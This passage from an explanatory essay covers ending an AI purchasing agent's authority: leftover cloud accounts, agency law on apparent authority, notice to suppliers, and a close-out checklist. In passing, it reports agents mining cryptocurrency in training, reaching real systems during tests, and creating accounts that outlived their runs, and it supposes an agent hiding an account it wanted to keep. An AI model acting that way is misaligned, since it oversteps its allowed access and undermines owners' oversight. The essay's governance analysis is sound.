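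Unlike ordinary use, training rewards agents for actions that raise their score, and agents may try many strange actions during it. One case from training is therefore weak evidence that a finished agent would mine cryptocurrency while doing office work.

### Reported cases and missing ones

The public learns about only some incidents. By September 2025, 22 companies had confirmed that the Drift theft affected them (The Hacker News, 2025), about 3 percent of the number that Google considered potentially affected. Others may have lost nothing or preferred to keep quiet. Khan's collection draws on public bug reports in English, so it leaves out overruns that companies dealt with privately and those in products whose code isn't public.

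Leftover resources are especially easy to miss because they may do no visible harm. A runaway loop produces a bill and stolen data may attract investigators, but a forgotten cloud account that costs two dollars a month might never lead to a report.

Even a careful search for cases doesn't produce a useful rate. AISI's ten runs out of 122 come to 8 percent, but most of the actions came from one agent's sustained activity, under conditions that ordinary users don't have. Anthropic searched its records after its models entered real systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

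All four incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner, where a mistake had connected the models to the internet, so the rate in those tests must have been higher than the overall four in 9.2 million. Neither rate can be used to predict what would happen at a company that gives its agent internet access on purpose.

Very few of these cases include a renewal. The reports on Drift don't mention when each customer last decided that it still needed the chatbot, and most of Khan's incidents involve a single job that went wrong. Investigators could fill this gap by recording when somebody created each credential or account in an incident, when the task that required it ended and when somebody misused it. For the Drift theft, those dates would show how many of the stolen tokens belonged to companies that had already finished with the chatbot.

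## Law and technical limits: accounts, contracts and contacts that are hard to take back

After the Drift theft, Salesloft could cancel the stolen tokens, but nobody could recover the customer records that the thieves had already copied. The purchasing agent's owner faces a milder version of this problem on March 31. The owner can withdraw the agent's access to the owner's supplier database without asking anyone, but has to get into the cloud account to delete its API key and contact a supplier to change what that supplier expects.

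### Accounts the owner can't get into

Suppose the agent opened the cloud account with its own company email address, where the provider sends password resets. If the company deletes that mailbox in its March 31 clean-up, it loses the easiest way into the account while the nightly price check keeps running. Cancelling the payment card wouldn't necessarily stop the program, and the company might still owe money for it.

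The company should therefore deal with the account first and the mailbox last. If the agent used an outside email service, the company may have to use invoices and card statements to persuade the provider that it owns the mailbox. The provider has good reason to be careful, since a thief could make the same claim.

Sending a new agent to close the old one's accounts may not work either. Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) describes a US case in which an online marketplace sued the developer of an AI agent that used customers' accounts. The court provisionally rejected the argument that an agent automatically has its user's right to access a platform. Its order against the agent is on hold pending appeal. If the ruling stands, the company might need the provider's permission as well as its own login.

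### Information that nobody can recall

An agent can disclose information during routine work. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that prepares a report from company records. If it sends the records to a hosted service instead of processing them on the company's own machines, another company gets a copy.

Suppose a purchasing agent emails one supplier the price another charges, hoping for a discount. If the company later withdraws the agent's database access, the supplier will still know the price. The company can ask the salesperson to delete the email, but it can't check for copies.

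Some disclosures are easier to repair than others. If the agent revealed a password, the company can change it so the old one no longer works. The company can't replace disclosed prices, customer names or plans in the same way.

The law also gives the owner less help than it would with a human buyer. A human agent has a duty not to use or pass on the owner's confidential information for anyone else's benefit. AI agents can't owe duties or be sued in their own name, as the Australian law firm Thomson Geer notes, so the owner would need a claim against a person or company. Preventing the disclosure is safer. Zhou and Zhang treat reading a document and sending it outside the organisation as separate permissions, so the agent could compare prices without being able to reveal them.

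### An order on April 2

The law of agency covers cases where one person acts for another. The person who gives the authority is called the principal, which here means the owner. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the US rules. A Restatement summarizes judge-made law and isn't a statute, though courts often follow it.

Actual authority comes from what the principal tells the agent, and it can end on an agreed date, such as March 31. Apparent authority comes from what an outsider reasonably believes about the agent, if that belief is traceable to the principal's words or conduct. Under section 3.11, apparent authority does not end just because actual authority does. It lasts until the outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still acts for the principal.

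Without this rule, a supplier would have to check the buyer's authority before every sale, which Singapore Law Watch argues would substantially raise the cost of doing business. The rule instead puts a burden on the principal that can be heavy.

A case in a textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong resembles the purchasing agent's situation. On July 10, a man named Meggs sold his sheet-metal business, its trade name and a list of its suppliers. Three days later, the buyer began ordering from a supplier that Meggs had last used four years earlier, and failed to pay. The court held Meggs liable for everything the buyer ordered until September 3, when the supplier received his letter about the sale.

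A Missouri appeal court reached a similar result when a law firm claimed fees from a company whose litigation manager had left. The company argued that there wasn't enough evidence of the manager's authority, according to FindLaw, but the court disagreed. As Ott Law's *Sherman, Taff and Bangert, P.C. v. Clark Equipment Company* summarises the ruling, a principal must tell outsiders who have dealt with its agent that the agency is over. If it doesn't, and they keep dealing with the agent unaware of the change, the principal remains bound.

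An outsider who deals with a former agent doesn't always win easily. Morris James' *Superior Court Denies SJ, Leaves For Jury Whether Agent Had Authority* reports a dispute over marketing services that a general manager signed for two days after his company removed him. The court refused to rule for the vendor without a trial and left the question of the manager's authority to a jury.

Two days also separate the end of the purchasing agent's mandate from April 2. Suppose a supplier accepts an order for paper that day. If courts treated the AI agent like a human one, the result would depend on when the agent sent the order and what the supplier knew:

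| What happened | Probable result |
|---|---|
| The agent sent the order on March 30, and nobody withdrew it | The company must pay, because the agent had actual authority when it ordered |
| The agent sent a routine order on April 2, and the supplier had heard nothing | The company must probably pay, because it had paid for similar orders before |
| The agent sent an order ten times the usual size on April 2 | Less certain, because the size might have made a reasonable supplier ask questions |
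| The agent sent an order on April 2, after the supplier had received notice | The company probably doesn't have to pay, unless it approves the order or keeps the paper |

To avoid the result in the first row, the company would have to withdraw the order before the supplier accepted it.

### Does the rule apply to software?

An AI agent probably isn't an agent in law. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes a Restatement comment that "at present" a computer program can't be a principal or an agent and is an instrument of the person who uses it. The words "at present" mean a future rule could differ. Kolt describes the comment's position as the apparent consensus but cites scholars on both sides. Some argue that a computer doing a human agent's job deserves the same legal treatment. Others reply that agency law would only add confusion, since a program can't agree to act for anybody.

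*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) raises a practical objection to treating software as a human agent. The law disciplines human agents with penalties, such as lost pay or personal liability for a deal, and these don't deter software. Desai and Riedl would use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve.

A company that wanted to avoid paying for the April paper might cite this uncertainty. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), principals usually argue either that the agency never existed or that the agent exceeded its authority. The first argument may not help when the agent is a program. If the program is only the company's instrument, its order may count as the company's own, and the private end date of its mandate would matter even less.

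The US E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents anyone from rejecting a contract solely because an "electronic agent" made it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. Baker McKenzie notes that courts still have to decide when an agent's action is attributable to someone, and that few US decisions explicitly mention AI agents. California bars defendants from arguing that their AI caused harm autonomously, though other defences remain.

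UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 that countries may enact. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled it, who benefited and how the parties usually dealt with each other. If a company left its agent running and the paperwork went to its office, most of these factors would point to the company. The action can still be attributed if its result was unexpected, but attribution alone doesn't settle who is liable.

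An optional article would stop the supplier from relying on the order if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the company didn't expect it. A company that forgot to switch off its agent might struggle to meet the first condition.

Commentators have mostly discussed chatbots that deal with customers. McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) treats apparent authority as an analogy and suggests that a company is more likely to be bound if it presents its chatbot as an official channel. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* goes further and argues that the doctrine already covers such chatbots, without their needing to be legal persons. In response to the worry that liability would discourage innovation, it argues that liability would give companies a reason to make their chatbots more accurate and keep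 people involved.

In the best-known decision, a Canadian tribunal in 2024 held Air Canada liable after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a fare. The decision is only indirect support because the tribunal found that the airline had been careless about the chatbot's accuracy, and that finding doesn't depend on whether software can have apparent authority.

Courts also have a reason to be stricter with owners of AI agents than with other principals. A human agent who exceeds their authority may have to compensate the outsider, as Singapore Law Watch explains. An AI agent can't pay compensation, so if the court releases the owner, the supplier may have nobody else to claim from. How courts will weigh this in a case about an expired mandate is still uncertain.

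### What notice to the supplier changes

Once the supplier knows that the mandate is over, it can hardly claim a reasonable belief that the agent still acts for the company. Telling the supplier would also help the company under UNCITRAL's optional article, because it shows that the supplier should have known the company expected no more orders.

The Meggs case suggests that the company should write to everyone the agent has dealt with, including former suppliers. The letter should reach them before April 1 and come from a person they can contact to confirm it. It should give the agent's email address, the end date, the name of whoever can now place orders, and instructions for any open orders. Notice doesn't cancel existing contracts, and the company can't notify suppliers it doesn't know about.

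The company could do better by giving notice at the start, telling both suppliers in early March that the agent may order up to $1,000 of office supplies until March 31. A supplier that accepted an order on April 2 would then have to explain why it ignored the date. The company would need to send a new message at each renewal, so the suppliers would expect the agent's authority to end when its permissions do.

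Desai and Riedl think software could make this more reliable than it is with people, because technical tools can require an agent to show whom it acts for and how much authority it has. The supplier's ordering system could check a live record before accepting an order. FBT Gibbons' *The Authority Problem* points out that an authenticated transaction isn't necessarily an authorised one. On April 2, a login could prove that the order came from the agent but not that its mandate had been renewed.

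The two businesses can also put the rules in a contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms written for the European Law Institute, which has not yet adopted them. Under these terms, the parties can list which automated systems may trade and limit the arrangement by time, amount or purpose.

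Removing the purchasing agent from that list would not always protect the company that owns it, because the draft has three alternative rules for orders from an unlisted system. One leaves the order outside the contract, so ordinary law decides. Another treats the use of the system as a breach. The third requires the company to honour the order and compensate the supplier for any losses. The company should therefore choose a rule stating explicitly that orders after the end date don't count, and still switch the agent off.

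### The case for keeping some relationships

Ending everything every month has drawbacks. Ding and colleagues point out that an agent with lasting memory can avoid repeating work and adapt to its user without retraining. The purchasing agent has a record of which supplier delivers on Fridays and which makes mistakes with large orders. Its suppliers know what the company usually buys and may give a regular customer better prices.

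A long relationship also gives an owner evidence about an agent. After seeing it complete 200 orders, the owner knows more about it than about a replacement that has completed none. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes between delegating to an agent whose abilities are fully known, one that has earned trust and one that is new, each with its own costs and level of confidence. An owner who ended the relationship every month would keep paying for a new agent, the least certain of the three.

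Frequent resets can weaken security. If an agent opens a new account every month because the company closed the last one, each new account is another that the company could lose track of. Suppliers who receive a termination notice and then a renewal notice every month may stop reading them. People approve most permission requests and grow less careful as requests accumulate, so asking an owner to renew harmless access leaves less attention for risky requests.

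These points support standing permissions for some low-stakes work. Tomašev and colleagues argue that trust should match an agent's real abilities, and that irreversible tasks, such as sending an email outside the company, need stricter limits than reversible ones, such as drafting it. On that reasoning, a purchasing agent with a good record could keep read access to a public price list and keep drafting orders between mandates, but it would need a current mandate to send or pay for an order.

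An agent can earn a good record by following easy orders, but the larger problem is that continuity can make the owner dependent on it.

Suppose another agent would save the company $100 a month, but switching would cost $1,500 in staff time and lost discounts. The switch would pay for itself in 15 months, but an owner who compared the cost with only the coming month's saving would renew. If the current agent's private notes and contacts added $100 to the cost of switching every month, the payback period would grow by a month with each renewal. The owner would still have the right to refuse, but would be less likely to use it each time.

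These figures are invented, and a company with simple needs might switch in an afternoon. But the example shows that the same contacts and knowledge can make an agent both worth keeping and costly to replace. The company can keep most of their value by holding the contacts and knowledge itself. The cloud account would be in the company's name, suppliers would write to a shared company address and know at least one employee, and the agent's notes would be in a format that a successor could read. The company could also give one month's purchasing to a different agent each year, to learn what switching costs before it has to switch.

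This makes it easier to pass the work to a successor, but the company must still decide which permissions the successor receives. A ledger that tracks revocation across successors can block a payment, but it can't stop a salesperson from trusting anyone who uses the old email address.

### Closing out the purchasing agent

The dates below assume that the company has decided not to renew, with $640 spent and a $50 order still unconfirmed.

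| Step | What the company does | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory, March 24 | Lists the agent's accounts, keys, scheduled programs, open orders and contacts, and checks the list against card statements, emails and access logs | Field records of forgotten agents and keys show the need; no test shows that this search finds everything |
| 2. Notice, March 27 | Stops the agent from placing new orders, then writes to both suppliers | Court decisions about human agents; extending them to software is reasoning |
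| 3. Transfer, March 30 | Moves the cloud account's login, recovery details and billing to an employee, and stops the price check | Mainly reasoning; test agents' fake accounts on GitHub, which outlasted individual runs, show that resetting a machine isn't enough |
| 4. Cancellation, March 31 | Withdraws database access and deletes the API key, any refresh tokens and, last of all, the agent's mailbox login | Prototype tests and the Drift response show that cancellation works where the issuer enforces it; the order of the steps is reasoning |
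| 5. Unspent funds, March 31 | Takes back $310 and keeps $50 set aside until the supplier replies | A formal proof supports holding back uncertain payments, if every payment goes through the ledger |
| 6. Independent check, April 3 | Has someone else try the old key, look for new charges and ask the suppliers whether they received the notice | Reasoning |

NHIMG's *What should organisations do when an AI agent is no longer needed* similarly recommends revoking access, retiring credentials and confirming that connected services are off before closing the project. This is industry guidance and includes no measurements of how well the steps work.

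As with the cloud account, the transfer has to come before the cancellation, because the agent's mailbox may hold the only way to recover a login. The company should keep receiving mail at that address for a few months after the agent loses access. A bill or renewal notice for a forgotten account may arrive there, and a supplier who missed the letter may write to it.

The agent can help with the inventory, because it may remember an account that appears in no company record. But it shouldn't be the only source, because it could leave out an account that it never noted or that it wanted to keep. The person doing the final check should therefore start from the card statements and access logs rather than the agent's list.

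Three days may be too soon to find everything. A cloud provider might bill for March in the middle of April, and an annual subscription might not appear again until the following March. The checker should look at the next card statement as well, and the company could block new charges from any merchant it doesn't recognise.

If the company renews instead, it can skip some of this work. It would send the suppliers a new end date, keep the cloud account in its own name and issue a new key for April. It would still need the inventory, the return of unspent money and the independent check. A named employee would also have to find out whether the unconfirmed paper order is coming.
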